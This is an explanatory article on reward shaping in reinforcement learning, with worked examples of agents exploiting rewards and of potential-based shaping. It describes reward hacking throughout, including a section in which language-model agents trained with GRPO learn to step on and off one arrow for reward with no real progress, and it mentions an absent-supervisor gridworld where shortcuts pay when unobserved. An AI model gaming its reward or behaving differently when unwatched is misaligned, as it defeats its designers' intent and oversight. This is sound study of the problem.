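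The goal was 1,000 metres away, as *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) notes, so an untrained agent had practically no chance of reaching it by accident. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their bicycle-riding agent for heading towards the goal and did not penalise it for heading away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and that their reward function rewarded this.

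The circles were around the starting point, and circles of that size would have kept the agent at least 950 metres from the goal. Many retellings wrongly place them around the goal, which would mean that the agent had arrived and kept moving.

A simple calculation shows how riding in such circles can earn reward. Suppose the agent gets one point for every metre by which the bicycle gets closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle of radius r, the bicycle gets 2r metres closer during half of each lap and 2r metres farther away during the other half. With a radius of 35 metres, a lap is about 220 metres long and earns 70 points. That is about 0.32 points per metre ridden, whatever the size of the circle. A straight ride earns a full point per metre, but only for 1,000 metres. The circling agent reaches the same total after about 3.1 kilometres and can continue earning points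 after that.

By the same calculation, an agent that could hold a straight line would earn three times as much per metre as a circling one for the first kilometre, until it arrived. The profit from circling may therefore not fully explain why the agent settled on it. Difficulty with steering probably contributed, since the agent had to learn to steer while keeping its balance. A signed reward would have removed the profit, because each lap would have earned 70 points and then lost them. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its goal.

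### A reward that stops at a boundary

A signed progress reward can still allow a loop if it applies in only part of the environment. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes an agent that had to find where a photograph was taken. The agent kept leaving the goal radius and re-entering it to collect a reward for turning.

A reward of the kind in *Think before Go*, which pays for distance everywhere but for turning only within a metre of the goal, can show how this works. Suppose the correct view faces north, and the robot has just crossed the northern edge of this zone, heading south. It turns in steps of 30 degrees, each move costs 0.01, and the turning reward is the reduction in angle, measured in radians. The robot can then do the following:

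- turn to face north, in six moves, for a turning reward of 3.14
- step forward, out of the zone
- turn to face south again, in six moves, with no charge for turning away from the correct view
- step forward, back into the zone

The two steps forward cancel out in the distance reward. The whole loop takes 14 moves and earns 3.14 − 0.14 = 3 points. If the robot had turned south inside the zone, it would have lost everything it gained by turning north.

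The robot can earn a reward for turning north inside the zone, then avoid the matching penalty by turning back outside it. One fix is to treat the robot's angle from north as 180 degrees whenever it is outside the zone. Stepping out while facing north then brings a penalty of 3.14, equal to the reward the robot can earn by coming back and turning north again.

### Targets that reappear

Agents can also move in loops to collect the same arrival bonus repeatedly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, and the targets reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

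The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets again and again. It timed its circles to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The agent scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally. This is stronger evidence of a loophole than its scoring 20% above human players, which an agent that was simply better at racing could also have done. No improvement in racing skill would have matched the agent's score, so this failure is the same kind as the shuttling robot's, where the policy that earned the most reward was not the intended one.

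The agent's timing matters because it can collect the targets again only after they reappear. If they took longer to reappear than a race takes to finish, the agent could collect the reward in the lagoon only once. A game designer might never notice that the reappearance time matters, since people who play a racing game mostly try to win the race. Score tracked racing progress for those players but not for the agent, which behaved very differently from them, as in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

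OpenAI's proposed remedies all add information that the score lacks. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or people could rate its episodes. OpenAI thinks a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent could also learn from many racing games that the goal is usually to finish, but it might also carry over a false lesson, such as that driving off the road never matters much.

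### A race in which cheating earns the same

Leike and colleagues adapted CoastRunners into one of their gridworlds, the boat race. Eight tiles form a square ring around a wall. The middle tile of each side has an arrow pointing clockwise, and the corner tiles are blank. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and it loses 1 point on every step. It is meant to complete laps as fast as possible, so the hidden performance score is clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement over a 100-step episode.

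A lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8, or 4 points. Stepping onto one arrow and back off takes two steps and earns 3 − 2, or 1 point. Both behaviours earn 0.5 points per step. No behaviour earns more over time, because the arrows alternate with corners, so the agent can enter an arrow at most every other step.

Discounting doesn't break the tie, because the rewards are the same at every step. An agent that starts in a corner and completes laps receives +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, and so does an agent that keeps stepping on and off the first arrow.

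In the lagoon, the agent earned more reward by using the loophole. In the boat race, moving back and forth earns the same reward as completing laps, yet both of the learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried ended up moving back and forth. They trained each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The most likely explanation is that moving back and forth is easier to learn, because the agent needs the right move in only two tiles, while a lap requires the right move in all eight. An agent that explores at random will tend to discover the shorter loop first, and it then has nothing to gain by changing.

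Leike and colleagues themselves ask how an agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth is a less valid way to earn reward than driving round the track.

In a later experiment, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, trained ten policies directly on the hidden score, and all ten learned to circle the track. They then altered each policy's network in many small steps, moving its choice of actions as far as possible from the original while trying to keep its proxy return the same. The three policies whose behaviour changed most ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, with no net progress. A designer who tracked only the proxy return could have missed the change. Huang and colleagues also report that a policy trained on the proxy alone learns the exploit without these alterations.

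The boat race has no finish line, so the intended behaviour is itself a loop with a positive total reward. Removing the reward from every such loop would also remove the reason to complete laps. The designer needs to remove the gain from the short loop and keep the reward for the long one. One way is to subtract 3 points when the agent steps backwards off an arrow. Going on and off then loses 2 points every two steps, while a lap still earns 4.

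### The boat race with language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the boat race with language models. They gave each model the grid as text, with one symbol for each kind of tile, and asked it to reason about the situation and pick a direction. The prompt also included the model's recent moves and what it had seen, but did not describe the objective or the rewards. To save computing time, they cut the episodes from 100 steps to 50.

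They first tested four models released in 2025, for 100 episodes each, without training them on the task. They then trained smaller models on the observed reward. The table compares the results with the scores for perfect laps and for perfect back-and-forth movement, both calculated from the rules. "Hidden" is the score for clockwise progress, which can be negative because anticlockwise moves subtract from it.

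| Model or behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps, calculated | 25 | 50 |
| On and off one arrow, calculated | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | −24.2 | −23.1 |
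| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | about 22 | near 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | −35.2 | −28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | about 22 | near 0 |

Without training, only Qwen3-235B-Thinking reliably completed laps. It gave up almost no reward to do so, since its observed reward of 24.1 is close to the most that any behaviour can earn in 50 steps. Çağatan and Zhao list a higher approximate maximum of 50, but they estimated it from the original gridworlds, where episodes were twice as long.

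GPT-5-mini is the paper's main example of an untrained model that exploits the reward. In one episode, it began alternating between two cells after step 36 and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. On average, however, it made about a lap and a half of net progress and earned well under half of the available reward. A model that exploited the reward throughout would have made no progress and earned 25. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5-mini's hidden score to 21.2. Because the prompt did not mention rewards, these results are better evidence of how well each model guessed the task than of what it would do for reward.

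Stating the goal helped a good deal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose by 31 points. It still scored less than half as much as Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no such instruction, and they conclude that an unclear task is not the main problem. But the instructed model earned only 6.8 in observed reward. If it had been collecting easy points instead of completing laps, its observed reward should have been close to 25. It seems to have been trying to go round the track and doing it badly. Giving the model more room to reason, without stating the goal, did not help.

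Training produced the clearest case of the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), running the model four times from the same starting point and reinforcing the runs that scored above the group's average. At every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the models learned to step on and off one arrow repeatedly. The 7B and 14B models reached an observed reward of about 22, close to the maximum, with a hidden reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao ran three seeds at 7B, but stopped the expensive 14B run before it had fully converged.

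The hidden score improved during training. The untrained 7B model moved anticlockwise more than clockwise and scored −23.1, while the trained models ended near 0. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the untrained model as the base policy, this would not count as reward hacking. The trained models still scored about 50 points less than they could have.

### Was it a failure to explore?

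Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration. They say a language model can read the grid well enough to spot the nearest reward at once, so it settles for that reward and never tries the lap, which they describe as the globally optimal policy.

But laps are optimal only by the hidden score. Over 50 steps, laps and back-and-forth movement both earn about 25, so the training reward doesn't favor laps. Suppose that three of the four runs in a group step on and off an arrow and the fourth completes laps. All four score close to the group average, so GRPO doesn't reinforce the laps, however often the model tries them. The trained models had about 3 points left to gain, and they could gain them just as well by making fewer mistakes while moving back and forth.

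Exploration probably affects which of the two behaviours a model learns first. Early in training, when a typical run scores −24, either would be a huge improvement, so training reinforces whichever the model happens to try. Stepping on and off an arrow takes fewer correct moves. Poor exploration can therefore explain how the models arrived at the exploit, but training didn't move them away from it because the two behaviours score the same.

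The tie also changes what the failed remedies can tell us. Çağatan and Zhao tried several:

- **Larger models.** The exploit appeared at all four sizes.
- **Finer credit.** They replaced GRPO with a method that also compares individual actions taken from the same state. They show results for two other gridworlds, where it made no difference.
- **Prompts that encourage exploration.** In another gridworld, these delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.
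- **A longer memory.** Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help in that gridworld either.
- **A bonus for randomness.** A small bonus for less predictable output left the boat race exploit in place, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

None of these alters how much reward a lap gives. Finer credit assignment could hardly have helped in the boat race, because the two behaviours produce the same reward at each step.

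A similar objection applies to the tests of the prompts and the longer memory in the absent supervisor gridworld. There, an agent that takes a shortcut loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always subtracts the 30. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more reward than the safe route, so even an agent that explored perfectly would take it.

The diagnosis fits a third gridworld better. In island navigation, the observed reward and the hidden score are the same, and an agent can earn about 45 by walking to the goal. The smaller models walked into the water instead, which ends the episode. They lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering, and they did not find the route to the goal. Finer credit assignment also failed here, which is evidence that the models weren't exploring enough. One 14B run reached the goal reliably, but other runs of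 the same size did not.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations in the boat race. If stepping backwards off an arrow took away 3 points, perfect laps would still earn about 25 over 50 steps, while going on and off one arrow would lose about 50. Models that still failed to learn laps under that reward would have an exploration problem.

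## Waiting near a waypoint and detouring to reach one

A waypoint reward can mislead an agent even when there is no loop to exploit. The agent may stop just short of a waypoint because arriving would lower its reward. Or it may take a longer route to the goal because that route passes through a waypoint.

### Stopping one step short

Suppose a robot has to pass waypoint A and then reach waypoint B, ten steps further on, where the episode ends. At every step it can move or stand still, and its reward is minus its distance, in steps, from the current target. As the robot approaches A, the reward rises from −3 to −2 to −1. When it steps onto A, the target switches to B and the reward drops to −10.

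One step short of A, the robot can wait for ever at −1 per step, which is worth

−1 − γ − γ² − … = −1/(1 − γ)

or it can go on to B, which is worth

−10 − 9γ − 8γ² − … − γ⁹

| γ | Waiting | Going on to B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 | −41.4 | Wait |
| 0.99 | −100 | −53.4 | Go on |

Whether the robot does better by going on or waiting depends on the discount factor, because the losses from going on come early and the gains come late. Going on gives the robot 9 less reward than waiting on the first step, 8 less on the second and so on, for a total of 45 less. From the eleventh step onward, it gives 1 more per step forever. With γ at 0.9, those later gains are discounted too heavily to make up for the early losses. The two choices are equal at a γ of about 0.981.

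A time limit has a similar effect. Without discounting, going on incurs a total penalty of 55, so it is better only if more than 55 steps remain. If the waypoints were 20 steps apart, going on would be better only with more than 210 steps left, or with a γ above about 0.995. The required time horizon grows roughly with the square of the spacing.

At a γ of 0.9, waiting is the best policy under this reward, so longer training would not help. An arrival bonus above 31.4 at A would. This may partly explain why Iwata and colleagues' robot, whose target also switched at each waypoint, only learned to swing when its reward included an arrival bonus.

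### When arriving ends the reward

Negative closeness rewards at least encourage the robot to finish, because finishing ends the penalties. Positive closeness rewards encourage it to stay near the goal and keep collecting them. Under the formula 1 − tanh(d/σ), with σ at 2, a robot standing one cell from the final goal earns 0.54 per step. Waiting there forever yields a discounted total of 5.4 at a γ of 0.9 and 53.8 at 0.99. Stepping into the goal earns only 1 for closeness plus the final reward. For finishing to beat waiting, the final reward therefore has to exceed 4.4 in the first case and 52.8 in the second.

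So a higher discount factor γ makes this robot more likely to wait, whereas it made the robot near waypoint A more likely to go on. A designer has to check the sign of the reward before changing γ.

A reward for staying alive can cause the same problem. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a small Pacman game, with 10 points for winning, −10 for losing and 1 for each food pellet. After 2,500 training episodes, it won 98.4% of its games. When they added a point for every step it survived, it won 12.9%. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. *Sight Over Site* (2025) describes an inspection robot that earned a positive reward for facing its target and exploited this by standing still while facing it.

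Safety rules can also discourage an agent from arriving. Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, trained simulated spacecraft to dock. Their training method shrinks all future rewards whenever the craft breaks a rule. One rule limited the craft's speed to 5 centimetres per second within half a metre of the dock. Just outside that zone, the craft could earn almost the full closeness reward without risk. A simulated small satellite entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task.

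Arora and colleagues analyse this with a model that has a hovering state and a goal state. Suppose that breaking the rule inside the goal cuts all later rewards by a further 30% at every step. Hovering is then better whenever its reward per step is more than 2.3% of the goal's, even though the goal also gives a reward at every step. To fix this, they add a second estimate of future success, which counts the steps the satellite spends correctly docked and ignores the reward cuts for breaking safety rules. With this estimate, the satellite completed 79.4% of its dockings. Compliance with the safety rules fell from 97.1% to 94.5%, entirely because of a rule about keeping the dock in view.

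### A waypoint worth holding on to

In these cases the agent avoids reaching the waypoint. If a waypoint instead gives a reward for every step the agent spends on it, the agent may go there and stay, even if the reward is small.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state. It can pass through a waypoint, where the reward is -1 per step, to a goal with reward M, and then it returns to the common state. If M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, a full round takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

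Now suppose the designer adds a reward of +1 at the waypoint to encourage the agent, a twentieth of the reward at the goal. A full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the waypoint earns 1 per step. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy. This happens because the agent can stay at the waypoint indefinitely but can visit the goal only rarely.

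This can also happen when nobody writes the waypoint reward by hand. If people compare short clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer clips that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard learning method can then reward an agent for being in a state based on how promising that state is. In one of their examples, an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward and stayed at the top of a ladder.

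### Making arrival worth more than waiting

In the example with A and B, the designer can remove the drop by measuring the whole remaining route. One step short of A, the reward is then −11 instead of −1, and it rises to −10 on arrival. At a γ of 0.9, waiting is worth −110 and going on is still worth −41.4. (Potential-based shaping can also count the waypoints already passed.)

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, use the same principle for robot tasks with several stages, such as grasping a door handle and then pulling the door open. The reward in stage k is

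k + α × tanh(score)

where the score comes from a classifier trained to tell runs that got past stage k from runs that did not. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any α below ½ guarantees that a later stage pays more than an earlier one. With their choice of ⅓, stage 1 pays between 0.67 and 1.33 and stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. But these rewards are positive, so if success ends the episode, the agent may still do better by waiting in the last stage.

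An arrival bonus can also make up for weak incentives near the end of a stage. In *FlowDPG* (2026), a robot had to open a case, handle a pod, close the case and put it down. The reward combined progress within each stage, a bonus for completing a stage and a bonus for finishing the task. Without the stage bonus, completing a stage was not rewarded much more than hovering near its end. Stage coverage ended at 76% without the stage bonus, 80% without the progress term and 60% without either. With both removed, the robot often skipped the pod and put the case straight down, because the reward did not distinguish an unopened case from one the robot had opened and closed again.

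Keeping every reward at or below zero avoids rewarding the agent for delaying the finish. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) recommend negative intermediate rewards that rise towards the goal. They tested this on a chain of 60 states with a subgoal every three states. When each subgoal gave −0.7 and ordinary states gave −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoal rewards. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards rose along the chain.

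In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) turn this into a rule that does not depend on distances. They sort states into tiers, with the goal at the top, and require each tier's reward to be lower than 1/(1 − γ) times the reward of the tier above. With γ at 0.9, the rewards could be 0 for the goal, then −1, −11 and −111 for the tiers below it. One step in any tier then brings a larger penalty than staying in the next tier up forever, so the agent moves up as soon as it can.

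The rule can backfire if a waypoint is in a dead end. Suppose the agent is in the −1 tier and has to step back through the −11 tier to reach the goal. Staying put is worth −10 and stepping back earns −11, so the agent waits forever. The rewards also grow so quickly from tier to tier that they cause numerical problems. When Zhou and colleagues scaled them to lie between −1 and 0, the upper tiers became almost indistinguishable. In one maze, learning slowed as they used more than five tiers, although it was still faster than with either of the other rewards they tried.

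Another remedy is to penalize the agent for delay. *CaPtain* (2026) trains agents that control robots by writing code and must declare when they are finished. In an earlier run, the share of episodes in which an agent completed the task without declaring it had risen to about 20% per round. *CaPtain* then added a penalty of 0.008 for each physical action and 0.005 for each request after success, up to a total of 0.45. It also ended any episode in which the goals had held for 15 requests in a row.

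### Taking the long way for a bonus

A one-time arrival bonus gives the agent no reason to wait on the waypoint, but it can still change the best route. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the robot can reach the goal directly in six steps or take a ten-step path through a waypoint with a bonus of 5. The direct path has a return of −6 and the longer one has a return of −10 + 5 = −5, so the robot takes the detour. With this step reward, a bonus of b makes any detour of fewer than b extra steps better than the direct path.

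If rewards are discounted, a large enough goal reward makes the direct path better, because that path earns it sooner. Without discounting, increasing the goal reward doesn't change which path is better, because both paths earn it.

Zhai and colleagues show this in a nine-by-nine maze with three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. The agent earned 2 points for picking up a key or opening a door, and each key could be picked up and each door opened only once. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. The table shows the average number of steps trained agents took when the goal was worth 10 points or 1,000 points.

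| Training episodes | Goal worth 10 | Goal worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

With γ at 0.9, reaching the goal on step 12 instead of step 24 adds about 23% of the goal reward to the return. That is 2.3 points when the goal is worth 10 and 225 when it is worth 1,000. All the bonuses on the 24-step route add up to 12, so the detour can give a higher return with the smaller goal reward but not with the larger one. Even with the larger reward, the agents took long routes at first and needed over 1,000 episodes to settle on the short one.

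### Why designers accept the detours

Once-only bonuses are still attractive because they can greatly speed up learning. In a similar maze with three routes, Zhai and colleagues trained 100 agents with bonuses and 100 without. After 40 episodes, 90 of the agents with bonuses reached the goal, compared with 3 of those without.

They explain the gain using value iteration, a method that keeps an estimate of future reward for every state. Each sweep updates every state from its neighbours, so information about a reward spreads back one step per sweep. In the corridor with the goal ten steps away, the goal's reward affects the starting cell's estimate after ten sweeps. With a once-only bonus in cell 5, five sweeps are enough to guide the robot from the start to the waypoint and from there to the goal. The number of sweeps needed depends on the longest gap between waypoints, not on the length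 of the whole route.

If every route passes through all the waypoints in the same order, as in the corridor, the agent also finds the shortest path. Where routes pass through different waypoints, the guarantee is weaker. Let B be the goal reward, b the bonus, and h the smallest number of steps between waypoints. Zhai and colleagues prove that, while a waypoint still stands between the agent and the goal, the agent heads for the nearest waypoint if

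γ + γʰ ≤ 1 and B < b/(1 − γʰ)

The first condition ensures that a nearby bonus is worth more than a series of bonuses starting one step later. With γ at 0.9, the waypoints must be at least 22 steps apart. At that spacing, the second condition limits the goal reward to about 1.1 times the bonus. An agent that always heads for the nearest waypoint will eventually reach the goal, because the bonuses run out, but it may take a long route.

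These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The nine-by-nine maze is too small to meet them, but agents still learned to reach the goal there. The proofs also assume that actions have predictable results and that all bonuses are equal.

### Paying once per place

Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents to make deliveries in London, Paris and New York, using street photographs taken about 10 metres apart. An agent reached its goal by coming within 100 metres of it. Between 200 and 100 metres away, it earned an early reward of

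(200 − d)/100 × the goal reward

where d is the distance in metres. To stop agents from collecting these rewards around the goal, Mirowski and colleagues gave them only once per photographed spot, and only while the distance was falling.

That rules out loops but not detours. An agent that goes straight to the goal, stopping at 190 metres, 180 metres and so on down to 110, earns 4.5 times the goal reward on the way. A slightly longer route with one more spot, at 145 metres, adds another 0.55. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer path could earn slightly more. They reported only the rewards for reaching goals, so the extra reward does not inflate their results.

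They gave early rewards only in this small area and relied mainly on a *curriculum*, which starts with easy tasks and makes them harder. At first, every goal was within 500 metres of the agent, and the limit then grew to as much as 5 kilometres. If early rewards covered a larger area, an agent might learn to follow the rising reward instead of reading the description of where the goal is. It would then be lost in a test without early rewards.

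### Taking the bonus back

A designer can remove the reason for a detour by subtracting the bonuses from every successful run. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) does this for agents that follow written instructions in a grid world. An agent told to put a red ball next to a green key might earn a bonus for going to the red ball, but it can earn each bonus only once per episode. If the agent completes the main task, *ELLA* reduces its last reward by enough to cancel all the bonuses after discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a bonus of 5 on step 5 of a ten-step run leads to a deduction of 5/0.9⁵, or about 8.5, on the last step.

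Every successful run then has the same return as it would without bonuses. In the earlier example, the ten-step path has a return of −10 and the direct path −6, so the detour no longer gives a higher return.

Unsuccessful runs keep their bonuses, because otherwise an agent that never finishes would have no net reward for partial success. To stop failure from paying better than success, Mirchandani and colleagues limit each bonus, λ, to

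λ < γᴴ × r / n

where H is the maximum length of an episode, r is the reward for finishing on the last possible step, and n is the number of different bonuses. In one of their single-room tasks, H is 128, r is 2, n is 36 and γ is 0.99. The limit is then about 0.015, while a quick success earns nearly 20. A bonus that small may do little to guide learning, so they suggest relaxing the limit when the designer knows that a good run is shorter or that fewer bonuses are available.

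If the designer relaxes it too far, the agent has a reason to wait again. An agent that had collected five bonuses of 0.5 would lose at least 2.5 by finishing on the last step and receive a reward of only 2.

The proof that the bonuses leave the best policies unchanged covers only situations where the agent can still complete the task in time. The state in the proof also includes the agent's history, because the final deduction depends on which bonuses the agent has already collected, and an agent without memory could not predict it.

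In tests with three training runs per method, the bonuses sped up learning in most of the six environments. They did not help where the main task was barely harder than the subtasks, and helped only slightly where there were more than 1.5 million possible instructions. The method needs a classifier to recognise when the agent has completed a subtask. Mirchandani and colleagues trained theirs on 15,000 positive and negative examples, and found that 2,000 worked just as well. With 100 examples, the classifier was right only 66% of the time, and the bonuses based on it were too noisy for the agent to learn from.

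## Paying only for net progress: potential-based shaping

*ELLA* lets an agent hold its bonuses until it finishes, then takes them all back at once. *Potential-based shaping* settles up at every step instead. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Roughly speaking, the agent gains when it moves to a higher potential and pays when it falls back. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. Φ can be any function of the state, even a badly mistaken one, although the proof depends on some conditions that are easy to break in practice.

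### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_N. After discounting, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves. These pairs cancel, which leaves

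γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first term is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. In an episode that never ends, it shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

In the corridor, the potential could be minus the distance to cell 10. The table shows the extra rewards for a robot that starts in cell 3 and can also stand still, with γ = 0.9.

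| Behaviour | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to cell 10 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.4, and so on down to 1.0 | 7 |
| Shuttle between cells 3 and 4 for ever | 1.6, −0.3, 1.6, −0.3, … | 7 |
| Stand still for ever | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, … | 7 |

The robot collects a total discounted shaping reward of 7 whatever it does, even if it stands still and receives 0.7 at every step forever. The three behaviours therefore differ only in task reward, which is highest for walking to the goal.

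Klassen applies the same idea to the bicycle on a short path, where a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction let the agent gain points by going forward and back. If the potential rises by 3 at each position along the path, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 4. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as with no shaping.

### The proof from the Bellman equation

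Ng and colleagues prove the theorem another way, which also shows what happens to the values an agent learns. Let Q\*(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, in which E is an average over the possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the next action a′:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

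Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The extra reward F has now appeared on the right. Writing Q̂ for Q\* − Φ gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. It has only one solution, so Q̂ must give the optimal values of the shaped problem. In each state s, Q̂ equals Q\* minus Φ(s) for every action, so the same action is best in both problems. The same argument with −F in place of F shows that every optimal policy of the original problem is also optimal in the shaped one.

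Klassen notes that the values shift by Φ(s) under any policy, not just the best one. A policy whose return is 0.1 short of the best possible with shaping is also 0.1 short without it. This is useful because training rarely finds an exact optimum. When γ is 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches the end of the episode and that the final state has zero potential.

### Why no other form is always safe

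Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

Potential-based shaping adds the same total reward, −Φ(s), on every route from a state s to the end of the episode. With any other added reward, someone could construct an environment in which two routes from the same state have different totals of added reward, say 3 and 1. If the task itself gives 0 on the first route and 1 on the second, the second route is better for the task, but its combined reward is only 2, compared with 3 for the first.

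Some other waypoint rewards are harmless too. A once-only bonus in cell 5 of the corridor does not change the best policy, because every route to cell 10 passes through cell 5. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward changes preserve the optimal policies of a single, fully known environment. These include many changes besides potential-based shaping, such as lowering the reward for actions that were already worse than the best one. But potential-based shaping is safe even when the designer does not know which actions are best. The other changes require that knowledge, and a designer who had it would have little need to train an agent.

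### A potential for several waypoints

Ng and colleagues suggest setting the potential to an estimate of the return the agent can still expect. They tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gives a reward of -1, and the agent moves in its chosen direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal therefore gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

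In a second grid, the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential is

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of how many steps the whole task takes. The task has five legs. An agent with n flags has completed n of them and is on average halfway through the next, so it has 5 − n − 0.5 legs to go, at t/5 steps each.

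If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises to −28, −20, −12 and −4 as the agent collects the flags, then to 0 at the goal. Because there is no discounting, the agent receives 8 points for each flag and 4 for the goal. The potential doesn't change between flags, so these rewards act as arrival bonuses. They give the agent no incentive to take a detour, because they add the same 36 points to every completed episode.

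The agent has to be able to see n, because it may cross the same square with one flag or with four, and the right direction from there depends on how many it has. Suppose the designer ignored n and gave the square with the first flag a potential 8 points higher than its neighbours. The agent would earn 8 for stepping onto the square and lose 8 for stepping off, so it would get no lasting credit for the flag. If the designer instead used n in the potential but hid it from the agent, the reward for a move would depend on something outside the agent's state, and the theorem would no longer apply.

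In the learning curves that Klassen reproduces, shaping helped in both grids. On the plain grid, early in training, agents without shaping needed the most steps to reach the goal, agents with half the potential needed fewer, and agents with the full potential needed the fewest. On the grid with flags, the simple formula worked better than no shaping, and a more finely tuned estimate of the remaining steps worked better still.

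### The potential has to be zero at the end

The cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) behind, which can change the best policy if episodes can end in different places or at different times. Suppose the goal is in cell 20 and worth 1, and the robot can end the episode early by opening a trapdoor in cell 8. The designer uses the cell number as the potential and makes no exception for endings, so the goal has a potential of 20 and the pit under the trapdoor has a potential of 8. With γ at 0.9, the two routes are worth

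- trapdoor, on step 9: 0.9⁹ × 8 = 3.10
- goal, on step 20: 0.9²⁰ × 20 + 0.9¹⁹ = 2.57

The robot does better by dropping through the trapdoor. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives a more extreme example with two final states. The first has a potential of 1,000 and a task reward of 0, and the second has a potential of 10 and a task reward of 100. The agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

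Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when it ends in a fall or at a time limit. This applies even if the same state keeps its usual potential when an agent passes through it. The robot then loses 8 points when it steps into the pit, which cancels everything it earned on the way. The trapdoor is worth 0 and the goal 0.14, the same as without shaping.

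An earlier proposal, also by Grześ, was to give no extra reward on the final step. That doesn't work, because the robot keeps the extra reward from earlier steps. In the example, it would keep 3.44 for reaching cell 8, compared with 2.70 for going to the goal.

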